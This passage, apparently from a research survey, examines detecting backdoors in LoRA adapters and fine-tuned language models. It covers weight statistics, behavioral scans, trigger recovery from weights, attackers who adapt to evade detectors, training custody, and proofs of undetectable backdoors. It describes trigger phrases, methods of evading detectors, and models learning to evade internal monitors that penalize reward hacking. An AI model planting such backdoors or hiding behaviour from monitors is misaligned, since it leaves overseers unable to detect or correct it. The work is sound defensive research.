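An informed attacker can also defeat PEFTGuard, but the backdoor then works less often. Sun and colleagues considered an attacker who trains a copy of the detector and adjusts the adapter's weights to evade it. In one test, 65% of the altered adapters escaped detection with no loss of ordinary accuracy, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.9% to 79%. In another, all of them escaped, and the success rate fell to 46%. Sun and colleagues consider this a substantial drawback for the attacker, though a backdoor that works almost half the time may still be enough for some attackers.

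### A norm statistic that fails at 7 billion parameters

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested much simpler statistics and repeated the experiment on several base models. The adapters labeled prompts as either harmless or injections, meaning text that tries to hijack a model with its own instructions. To plant a backdoor, Lelle put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a citation of an internet standard) in front of injection prompts and labeled them harmless. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, adding 25 such examples to 546 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

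Each adapter changed 196 matrices. For each matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of B × A by the square root of the number of weights, which gives the typical size of the change to a single weight. The best detector was the standard deviation of these 196 values, which is high when training changed some matrices much more than others. Computing it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

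At 1.5 billion parameters, this statistic had an AUC of 1.000. In units of 10⁻⁴, it ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 for four clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for 30 poisoned ones. The gap between the groups is about 1%, roughly a third of the spread among the clean adapters, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have scored above the threshold.

The table shows how this statistic and a related one, the average of the 196 values, did on the three base models.

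| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, standard deviation | AUC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The failure at 7 billion parameters comes from variation between random seeds, the numbers that determine a training program's random choices. Lelle compared the average shift that poisoning causes in the statistic with the statistic's standard deviation among clean adapters that differ only in their seeds. In the smaller model, the shift was 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ and the standard deviation was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4.2. In the larger model, the shift was only 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ and the standard deviation was 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of about 0.26.

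At 7 billion parameters, every adapter, clean or poisoned, scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (again in units of 10⁻⁵) if trained with seed 1 and between 6.23 and 6.42 if trained with seed 42. So every clean adapter with seed 42 looked more suspicious than any poisoned adapter with seed 1. Someone who downloads an adapter usually doesn't know its seed and so can't correct for it.

Some adapters in the 7-billion-parameter group had as few as three poisoned examples in their training data, but weak backdoors don't explain the result. Adapters with 15 poisoned examples had the same average score as the clean ones, 6.13, even though their backdoors worked on 96% of triggered prompts. More clean adapters wouldn't restore the separation, because the two groups' scores overlap.

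Lelle attributes the variation to the adapter's random starting weights. But the same seed also set the order of the training examples and the choice of which to poison, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The smaller shift in the larger model fits TrojAI's spare-capacity explanation. The increase in noise is a separate problem. PEFTGuard's high accuracy on other 7-billion-parameter adapters suggests that reducing the weights to a single number may lose evidence that a classifier trained on all of them can use.

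### Different models need different features

On Llama, the average separated the groups perfectly, but the standard deviation did not. Lelle suggests this reflects what the two models learned. The smaller Qwen model responded to almost any citation containing "RFC". Llama responded to almost any phrase starting with "per", including "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which has the same first token (a unit of text a model reads) as the trigger. A narrow rule might need large changes in a few matrices, while a broad rule might need small changes in many.

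Six adapters are too few to test this idea. With three on each side, a feature unrelated to poisoning has a one-in-ten chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other. Lelle reports ten features for Llama, so on average one would separate the groups by chance. Four features separated them, but three of those are averages of the same norms and tend to rise and fall together.

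Thresholds also depend on the adapter's rank. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. This dependence is easier to handle than dependence on the seed, because adapter files normally list their rank and the statistic still separated poisoned from clean adapters within each rank.

The two studies differ on which features matter. In the five-number version of the layer-21 detector, kurtosis and the largest singular value's share made up 80% of the weight in the final score, and the norm made up less than 10%. In Lelle's tests, norms worked best and measures of concentration were close to guessing. The choice of clean adapters may explain part of the difference. Lelle's adapters all did the same task with the same training settings, so a 1% difference in size could stand out. Puertolas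 Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters from eight sources of training data, which probably differ in size for harmless reasons. Adapters on a public platform vary at least as much, so a norm threshold would probably do worse there than in Lelle's tests.

### Testing the same adapters by their behavior

Lelle also built a behavioral detector, which allows a direct comparison. It puts each of about 20 phrases in front of a set of injection prompts and records how often the adapter classifies the prompts as harmless. The score is the success rate of the most effective phrase minus the average for all phrases. If one of 20 phrases works on 60% of prompts and the rest never work, the average is 3% and the score is 0.57.

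At 1.5 billion parameters, a behavioral-score threshold of 0.025 caught all 30 poisoned adapters and passed all four clean ones, even when the exact trigger was not among the phrases tested. The same threshold worked at 7 billion parameters, where one clean adapter scored 0.016 and six poisoned ones scored at least 0.38, and on Llama, where one clean adapter scored 0.012 and three poisoned ones scored at least 0.168. The threshold probably carries over because the score measures how many answers a phrase changes, which means the same thing for every model. The normal size of a weight change, by contrast, depends on the base model, the rank and the seed.

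However, the comparison favors the behavioral detector. At 7 billion parameters, it was tested on only one clean adapter, while the weight statistic was tested on four. The phrases also included five other RFC citations, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger would be lucky to choose. When the phrases included no RFC citations, the detector missed five of the 30 poisoned adapters at 1.5 billion parameters. The weight statistic caught all five, so the two methods worked best together at that size.

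A second trigger, a phrase claiming administrator authorization, was harder to detect. The backdoors worked on 67% to 90% of triggered prompts. But when none of the test phrases resembled the trigger, the three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029. The threshold of 0.025 would have missed two of the three poisoned adapters and flagged the clean one. Random tests of the 20-input network have the same weakness.

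The two methods also disagree about failed attacks. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Lelle trained one adapter each with three, five and ten poisoned examples, too few to create a working backdoor. The trigger succeeded on at most 1.7% of prompts. The weight statistic was above the clean range for all three adapters. Lelle reports a behavioral score only for the one with five examples, and the behavioral detector did not flag it. Whether the weight flags are correct or false alarms depends on whether the goal is to find attempted sabotage or dangerous behavior. Contradictory training labels might also raise the statistic even without a trigger. Lelle did not test this by training adapters on mislabeled examples that lacked one.

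### Changed weights and the cause of the behavior

A weight flag might at least tell an investigator where to look. At 1.5 billion parameters, the largest changes were in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. In Qwen, the MLP's gate and up matrices are each applied to the input, their results are multiplied together, and the down matrix turns the product into the MLP's output. Compared with clean adapters, the average norm in poisoned ones was 2.9% larger for the gate matrices, 2.6% for the up matrices, 1.9% for the down matrices and 0.4% to 1.4% for the attention matrices. Because the gate matrices changed most, Lelle first thought the backdoor ran through them, then tested the idea with activation patching, using replacement activations from another adapter. He et al. used the same method with replacement activations from another input.

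Lelle ran a clean adapter on 30 injection prompts containing the trigger and saved the outputs of one type of matrix. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on the same prompts, replacing that matrix type's outputs with the saved ones in four neighboring layers at a time. If the backdoor depends on those outputs, replacing them should stop it from working.

Without any replacement, the backdoor worked on 73% of the prompts. Replacing the gate outputs lowered this to 10% in the most effective group of layers. The lowest rate was 3% for the down matrices and 47% for the value matrices, which are part of attention. Replacing the down outputs brought the rate below 30% in 13 of the 25 groups of layers, compared with six for the gate outputs. The down matrices therefore had the strongest effect on the backdoor, although they were not the ones that grew most. The effects were strongest in the middle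 and later layers.

The test used one clean and one poisoned adapter, and the difference between 10% and 3% is two prompts out of 30. The down matrices also produce the output of the whole block, so replacing their outputs removes whatever the gate and up matrices contributed. The result therefore doesn't show that the changed weights in the down matrices store the backdoor. Testing that would require restoring the weights of one type of matrix at a time and checking whether the trigger still works.

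## Reading a trigger from weights when the attacker knows the test

An auditor who suspects tampering still has to find the input that activates the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could sometimes read the attacker's intended output from an adapter's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify one of the trigger's words from the weights, without running the suspect model. Khilar also tested the method against informed attackers, who know which test the defender will use and adapt to it, and two of them defeated it completely.

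### The planted backdoors

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. Many prompts included a guess by the user, such as "I think the answer is Quito" in a question about Peru, and the models learned to give the right answer anyway. In the training data for the backdoored models, one prompt in eight began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and the training answer agreed with the user's guess, right or wrong. After training, the backdoors worked on nearly every triggered prompt, and the models still answered about 88% of ordinary prompts correctly.

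Guessing such a phrase is impractical because SmolLM2, the model in most of the experiments, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows 2.4 billion two-token phrases. To make the trigger harder to find, Khilar added decoys, similar phrases such as "Quartz tally:" that came with honest answers. Khilar also kept the embedding table fixed in every fine-tune. This table converts each token into its first list of numbers, and some earlier methods search it for triggers.

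The auditor has the suspect model's weights, its base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of the same base. These fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task. The method needs no backdoored examples, whereas the layer-21 adapter detector needed 100 for calibration.

### From a weight difference to a word

The auditor first subtracts the weights of one clean fine-tune, the reference, from the suspect's weights. Each matrix ΔW in the result reflects how the suspect's training differed from the reference's, and most of that difference concerns the ordinary task.

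The auditor then measures how strongly ΔW acts on each token. A token's list of numbers changes as it passes through the layers, so the embedding table shows only what the first layer receives. To find what later layers receive, Khilar runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year", and averages the results. This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect. The measure is called salience:

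σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖ over the matrices at one site

Here x(k) is token k's representation when it reaches the layer, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A site is a group of matrices that receive this representation. Each layer has two sites, one in attention and one in the MLP.

Suppose ΔW has the rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.5). It maps a token represented as (1, 0) to (0.1, 0), which has length 0.1, and a token represented as (0, 1) to (0, 0.5), which has length 0.5. The change acts five times as strongly on the second token. If fine-tuning trained a model to react to one word, the changes to the matrices that receive that word should act on it unusually strongly.

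Next, the auditor compares each token's salience with its normal range:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The auditor finds the normal range by comparing clean models with one another. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and the auditor computes token k's salience for the difference within each pair. The mean of these ten values is μ(k) and their standard deviation is s(k). Khilar sets a minimum for s(k), because a tiny s(k) would turn a trivial difference into a huge score.

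Suppose one token has a salience of 8.0 in the suspect, and its clean pairs average 7.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 0.8, which is unremarkable. Another token has a salience of 2.0, but its clean pairs average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 6. The second token therefore ranks above the first by z, despite its lower salience.

Khilar's rule computes z at ten sites, two in each even-numbered layer from 0 to 8. A token's final score is its highest z at any site, because a trigger might be detectable at only one. The rule discards punctuation, numbers and fragments shorter than three letters, then returns the highest-scoring token that remains. It would therefore miss a trigger made entirely of digits or words of one or two letters.

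### Why raw scores fail

When Khilar computed raw salience for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores correlated at 0.78. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions, so a high raw score mostly reflects the base. In one comparison, z found all three triggers, while raw salience found none. How much z helps depends on the model. In an earlier round of tests, raw salience found 11 of 12 triggers on SmolLM2 but none of three on GPT-2-medium.

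SmolLM2 splits "Quartz ledger:" into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Khilar's rule ranked "ledger" first in the whole vocabulary. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, because two of the decoys, "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", contain the same word and are harmless.

Because of this overlap, "ledger" also occurred more often in training than a word from a single decoy, which could have raised its score. Frequency alone probably doesn't explain the result, though. In an earlier test with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", raw salience ranked "protocol" between first and fifth in three backdoored models, but 107th in a model that had learned only honest answers to the same phrases.

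### Results on ordinary backdoors

Khilar committed to a written scoring rule before building the triggers for the main test. When attackers did not try to evade it, the rule returned a trigger token for all 14 models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The rule needed no adjustment between the two architectures, although they arrange attention and store their weights differently. It also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because even the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of questions correctly.

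The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases. Khilar had also used the two GPT-2 phrases in earlier experiments that helped decide which layers to inspect. Even if all 14 results were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 81% (at 95% confidence).

The rule's evidence came from early layers, where Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues saw little separation between clean and poisoned adapters. Khilar attributes the difference to the type of training, since these models were fully fine-tuned rather than trained with adapters.

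An auditor can also use these scores to flag a model without identifying its trigger, by checking whether the suspect's highest score exceeds the highest score of any held-out clean model. At first, this test caught every backdoor but also raised false alarms. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical clean size before comparing them, which reduced the number of clean models flagged from two of six to none. The test still detected every backdoored model in that run. But with only six clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%. The false alarms resemble Lelle's problem with random seeds, where a harmless training choice moved the statistic more than the backdoor did.

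### Attackers who adapt to the test

Researchers often leave out attackers who know the test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, list them as future work. Khilar built a series of such attackers, and the table shows how often the rule still identified a trigger token and what the attacker gave up to evade it.

| Attacker | Triggers recovered | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no attempt to evade | 14 of 14 | – |
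| Avoids some of the inspected layers | 12 of 14 | None |
| Avoids some of them and disguises it | 10 of 12 | None |
| Avoids all of them and disguises it | 0 of 16 | Half the backdoors lost in one version, none in the other |
| Adapts to the statistic itself | 0 of 2 | None |

The rule did well as long as the attacker left part of the inspected range in use. Its misses in the second and third rows all came from one trigger phrase, "Pelican dossier:", for which it returned related words such as "folder", which belongs to a decoy. Khilar therefore treats the SmolLM2 results as one finding with a 25% miss rate rather than several independent successes. The rule also recovered both triggers when the attacker used a quarter or double the usual learning rate.

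The attacker in the fourth row succeeded every time. Khilar built two versions of the attack, with eight models each. In one version, four of the eight backdoors stopped working, so Khilar concludes that the attack has a significant drawback. In the other, all eight worked on every triggered prompt. An attacker would choose the second version and effectively avoid the drawback.

The attacker in the last row knew the formula and needed nothing the defender has. Khilar tried this on two trigger phrases with four variants of each. All eight backdoors worked on every triggered prompt and ordinary accuracy stayed at 88%, but the rule never returned a trigger token. The evasion hid one phrase better than the other. A token from "Quartz ledger:" still ranked between second and eighth in the vocabulary, while the best token from "Pelican dossier:" fell to between 161st and 863rd. Khilar trained only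 one model per variant, so these ranks might change with another seed.

Evading a detector can damage the backdoor. Sun and colleagues' attackers evaded PEFTGuard only by making their backdoors less reliable. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studies backdoors that make a language model ignore part of its input. There, training a model to evade a probe destroyed the backdoor and damaged the model's general ability. The damage seems to depend on whether the backdoor needs the feature that the detector measures.

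Evasion can also arise without a human attacker, which matters for misalignment that nobody planned. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that language models can learn to evade an internal detector when training penalizes them for being flagged. A developer who trains a model until the flag disappears may have removed the bad behavior or only hidden it from the detector. It would be safer to keep some structural tests out of training and use them only to check the finished model.

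### How a selection rule can help the attacker

Khilar settled on inspecting a fixed range of layers after trying three versions of an alternative, in which the auditor inspects the layers that training changed most in the suspect model.

The first version of the test inspected the earliest layers with any change. It recovered 6 of 8 triggers when attackers simply avoided changing some layers, but 0 of 10 when they disguised the avoidance, because the disguise led it to inspect harmless changes.

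The second version ignored any layer whose change was small by the standards of clean models. This brought recovery back to 6 of 8, but a better disguise reduced it to 0 of 8. This version also failed on undisguised models trained at a quarter of the learning rate, because their changes were small in every layer and the rule selected none to inspect.

Another flaw in this second version was that collecting more clean models could only make the test easier to pass. Its threshold was 0.8 times the smallest change found in any clean model, relative to the typical clean change. If the smallest ratio is 0.96, the threshold is 0.77. Adding a clean model with a ratio of 0.85 lowers the threshold to 0.68, while adding one with a ratio above 0.96 leaves it unchanged.

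The third version compared each layer with the suspect model's own typical layer. No attacker in that series of tests beat it, but the closest came within 4% of the threshold, and Khilar expects a slightly stronger one to succeed.

Khilar concludes that an attacker can control where a defender looks if the defender chooses based on the size of the suspect's weight changes. The final rule uses almost no information from the suspect. It skips a site only if the weights haven't changed at all, because z isn't meaningful there. An attacker can't steer the inspection within a fixed range, but can still hide the backdoor outside it, as the 0 of 16 result shows. Khilar also chose the range knowing how some of the earlier attackers behaved, so its success against them is weaker evidence than success against new ones would be.

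Inspecting more layers didn't solve the problem. In one model that had escaped detection, a trigger token ranked first in three later layers (14, 16 and 18) on their own, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. Some sites produce high scores even in clean models, and those scores obscured the site that had the evidence. Khilar tried dividing each site's scores by the highest score a clean model produces there, but recovery of ordinary backdoors fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8 because the noisiest sites also had the strongest evidence.

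### What the trace represents

The rule finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the rule inspects to their base-model values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Other tests located the behavior in roughly the first eight layers, with so much redundancy that no four neighboring layers were essential. The trace can also outlast the behavior, so the rule may flag a backdoor that no longer works. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during an evasion attempt, but the rule still ranked its trigger first. Lelle's weight statistic likewise flagged failed attacks.

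A trace can still help a defender. In six other backdoored models, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before running the model. This cut the backdoor's average success rate on triggered prompts from 100% to 5%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. In a related test, retraining for one pass on clean data, a common response to suspected tampering, left the success rate at 99%.

All these results come from one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. Every model had a fixed embedding table and the same kind of planted misbehavior. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Khilar tried only raw salience, which ranked "protocol" no higher than 370th. Lelle's norm statistic worked at 1.5 billion parameters but failed at 7 billion, so success on smaller models is weak evidence about large ones. Khilar also didn't compare the rule with methods that run the suspect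 model, such as Microsoft's scanner, on the same models.

### Secret and varied tests

A defender might respond by keeping the test secret. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend this for filters that remove poisoned training data, since attackers who don't know how a filter works will find it harder to design data that passes. *What the Model Cannot See* provides some support, reporting an attack that succeeded against a stand-in for the detector but failed against the real one. The real detector's measure was 1.97 for the base model and 7.31 for the altered one, so trying to make the model look normal had made it more conspicuous.

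Keeping a detector secret protects it less if it shares weaknesses with detectors the attacker can train against. Wong and colleagues trained a model against one AI judge, whose accuracy then fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. An attacker who can submit many models and see which ones pass can also learn to evade a secret test without seeing its formula.

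A defender can also vary the test. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied models that leak secrets through innocent-looking text, and found that changing the test data restored detection in all five models that had evaded their probes. We can't infer from this whether an attacker who expected the new data would still have evaded detection.

Wong and colleagues also compared real monitors with simulated ones that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy discouraged cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The real monitors made systematic mistakes, which the model could learn to exploit. Adding random errors to a real detector wouldn't give the same benefit, because its blind spots would remain. A defender would need several detectors with different blind spots.

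### Several candidates instead of one

In all eight models that adapted to Khilar's statistic, a trigger token still ranked first at one or more sites. The rule lost this evidence only when it combined the sites into one answer. Khilar suggests reporting the top token from each site, ten in all, and says this would have found the trigger in all eight models. For "Quartz ledger:", however, the site was in layer 12, outside the range the rule inspects, so the auditor would have to include later layers.

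Every model produces ten top tokens, so the list alone doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. The auditor has to run the suspect model on each candidate, which gives up the advantage of inspecting only the weights. The auditor also has to know what misbehavior to look for. The backdoors here make a model agree with a user's wrong guess, so testing "Quartz ledger:" on questions without a guess would probably reveal nothing. Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads a longer list would produce on clean models. An attacker could also adapt to the list, perhaps by combining the two methods that already work, but Khilar hasn't tried that combination.

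### Custody of the training process

Both attackers who defeated Khilar's rule controlled how the model was trained, which someone who can only slip poisoned text into public training data can't do. If a developer can prevent unauthorized changes to the training process, the remaining outside attackers should be more like the ordinary ones, whose triggers Khilar recovered in 14 of 14 cases.

Banerjee and Aarne propose signed records of each saved version of a model, tamper-proof logs and approval by several people before release. A finished model is easy to check against its record, because any change to the weights changes their hash, a short code computed from the file. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare against, and saving everything at each step would take enormous storage.

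In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) have an auditor repeat training steps as they happen. The developer reports the data and settings for a step, the auditor recomputes the update for the last layers only, and a large difference from the developer's update means the report was false. Checking took as little as a third of the training time. For most of the models, it revealed hidden poisoning of about 10% of the examples in a step. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the auditor needed the same hardware as the developer.

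*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about scale. Methods for verifying a whole training run work on models with about 1 billion parameters but aren't yet efficient enough for the largest models. Training inside secure hardware is an alternative, but then the user has to trust whoever certifies the hardware, usually its manufacturer.

Even a perfect record would show only that the developer followed the declared procedure, so the check would pass if the declared data contained poison that nobody noticed. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that even with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could plant a backdoor in a very large model by supplying 0.0003% of its training data. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that a record of where a model came from does not reveal a backdoor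 that an authorized builder inserted. An insider might also tamper with the monitoring system. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* raises this risk in arguing that governments should obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate.

Custody and weight inspection therefore cover different risks. Custody can limit who adapts a model to a known test, while inspection might catch poisoning that an honest process missed. Custody offers little protection against misalignment that arises in ordinary training, because an accurate record would show that everyone followed the procedure.

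## What mathematical proofs allow and rule out

Two of Khilar's attackers beat one test, which leaves open whether a better test would have caught them. A mathematical proof can sometimes settle this for every possible test. But such a proof needs an exact definition of what the test must distinguish, and researchers have chosen different definitions.

### What counts as a clean model

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines a clean model purely by its behavior. A classifier is clean if it does its intended task and has no planted trigger. Any classifier that gives the same answers as a clean one on every input is therefore also clean, whatever its weights look like.

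Under this definition, flagging structure that never affects the output is an error. For example, any alarm about the added neuron in the 20-input network is false if a later weight of zero cancels the neuron's output. A detector would also have to produce the same result for the two networks that output the same image of a skull, however tangled one of them is.

Other researchers define the problem by a model's history. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as backdoored if someone tampered with its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares a suspect model with models that an honest run of the same training program would produce. If tampering with the data defines a backdoored model, Lelle's weight statistic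 correctly flagged the adapters whose backdoors had failed.

An auditor may still care about a disconnected neuron, because a later change to a single weight could connect it. The behavioral definition covers only the model as delivered.

### No detector works against every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues asked whether a universal detector could exist. Such a detector would have to work without knowledge of the attack, for every kind of clean data and every kind of poisoned data that differs enough from it. They proved that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, no such detector can guarantee better results than guessing.

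For example, suppose clean images are spread evenly over a huge number of possibilities, and the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret thousandth of them. The two sources are almost completely different statistically, yet every poisoned image is also a possible clean image. The only detectable difference is that images from the smaller set start to repeat sooner, and with enough possibilities neither set repeats in practice.

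When the number of possible examples is finite, a large enough training set makes detection possible. Pichler and colleagues calculated that the minimum size for a 10% error rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. The minimum is about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and at least 10⁵ for a table of heart disease records. For the MNIST images of handwritten digits, it is at least 10⁹⁴², far more than anyone could collect. These minimums apply even to a detector given the training data and an exact description of clean data, which is much more than anyone could learn from a model's weights.

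This is a worst-case result that also covers harmless tampering. Poisoned images like those in the example might not create a working backdoor. Real images also aren't spread evenly across the space of possible pixel values. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings, but conclude that designers have to make assumptions about the data or the attack. PEFTGuard's trouble with unfamiliar triggers fits this conclusion.

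### A game about one suspicious input

A defender could instead wait until the model is in use and judge each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze this as a game between an attacker and a defender. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class. Every function in the class answers 0 or 1.
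2. Chance picks the trigger, by drawing one input from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides what the defender sees, either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other inputs, and then has to say which pair it is.

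The trigger has to be random. Otherwise the attacker could take two functions that disagree on one input, make that input the trigger and call either function the original. The attacker must also choose the original before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an original that outputs 1 there, then backdoor it by moving the 1 to another random input. The defender would almost always see a function with a single 1 and an input on which it outputs 0, whether or not the function was backdoored.

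The defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The class above has a VC dimension of 1, because its functions can answer either 0 or 1 on any single input, but none answers 1 on two inputs. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

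Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

and no better. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins nearly every time if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension.

To see how, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender runs the suspect function on 200,000 random inputs, trains a fresh model on the answers, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The chance that the backdoor changes any of those random inputs is less than 20%. If it changes none, the fresh model has learned only from the original function's answers, and its prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this with new random inputs, takes a majority vote, and flags the suspicious input if the vote disagrees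 with the suspect function. With enough repetitions, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

The prediction method behind this guarantee is too slow for large problems. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can use random labeled examples to find a function that is very probably close to the right one. The defender can make the predictions with that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

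If the class is rich enough to contain all Boolean circuits of moderate size, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes that it is possible to obfuscate programs, which means rewriting them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs that behave the same. ARC notes that such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. However, the proof shows only that some circuits defeat every fast defender, and the networks people train may not be among them.

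### A structural test with a proof behind it

Christiano and colleagues found a defense for decision trees that uses the model's structure. A decision tree checks one yes-or-no variable at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 20 checks receives about one input in a million.

Suppose a backdoor may change the answer for at most one input in a trillion, or about one in 2⁴⁰. The original tree and the backdoored tree each send the trigger down a path to a leaf, and the two leaves give different answers. The backdoor therefore changes the answer for every input that passes all the checks on both paths. If the paths had fewer than 40 checks between them, more than one in 2⁴⁰ inputs would pass, so at least one path must have 20 or more checks. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1%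 of random inputs go that deep, because each such leaf receives at most one input in 2²⁰. The defender can therefore flag any input that goes through 20 or more checks, with few false alarms.

This takes no longer than running the tree once. It is also a case where unusual structure provably indicates a backdoor, but the warning applies to an input rather than to the model. An input that reaches a deep leaf is suspicious, but finding one of these leaves in a suspect tree doesn't prove that the tree has a backdoor, because a clean tree can contain hundreds of deep leaves.

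The idea is harder to apply to other models. In a Boolean formula, a defender might look for inputs that produce a rare pattern of signals at some gate. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input, but every gate in it receives each possible pattern on at least one in eight random inputs, so no pattern is rare. The same formula written another way has a part that almost never switches on. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting a formula before inspecting it, since whether a pattern looks rare can depend on how the formula is written.

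### Backdoors that no auditor can detect

Three theorems concern auditors who examine a whole model without a suspicious input to start from.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain networks with one hidden layer from any efficient auditor who sees all the weights and training data. Their proof assumes that some well-studied problems in cryptography and statistics are as hard as researchers believe. Choudhary and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in standard pretrained image classifiers from any efficient auditor who sees all the weights, if a statistical problem called Sparse PCA is hard. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether certain deep networks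 have a backdoor. Their result requires a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, along with some further restrictions.

An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. The theorems describe what happens as models grow, so they don't give the number of hours needed to find a backdoor in a particular model.

The backdoor built by Bogdanov and colleagues lets an attacker change any input drastically while the network's output barely moves. Honestly trained networks of the same type also have such pairs of inputs, but the attacker knows where they are in the backdoored network. The proof needs a cryptographic assumption only to show that no efficient algorithm can find the pairs without the attacker's knowledge. A structural flag can't detect the backdoor, because the backdoored model isn't unusual.

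The theorem for image classifiers has a gap that matters for structural flags. Choudhary and colleagues compare backdoored models with specially altered copies of a benign model, which give the same answers as the original. They argue that these copies don't have to resemble the products of ordinary training because, under their behavioral definition, a sound detector must not flag them. But the proof doesn't settle whether an auditor could distinguish both groups from ordinary models. Such an auditor would catch the backdoors but also wrongly flag the altered copies. If honest suppliers rarely alter models this way, those false alarms might be acceptable. The other two theorems don't have this gap, because they compare backdoored models with honestly trained ones.

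Choudhary and colleagues also tested their attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it worked on more than 93% of triggered images. Across all the tests, it reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, a drop that a buyer might notice if they knew the original's accuracy. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All three search for triggers rather than examine weight statistics.

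### Why poisoned labels can't hide a rule

In each of these theorems, the attacker writes some of the weights directly or controls the random numbers that training uses. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but too hard for anyone else to learn.

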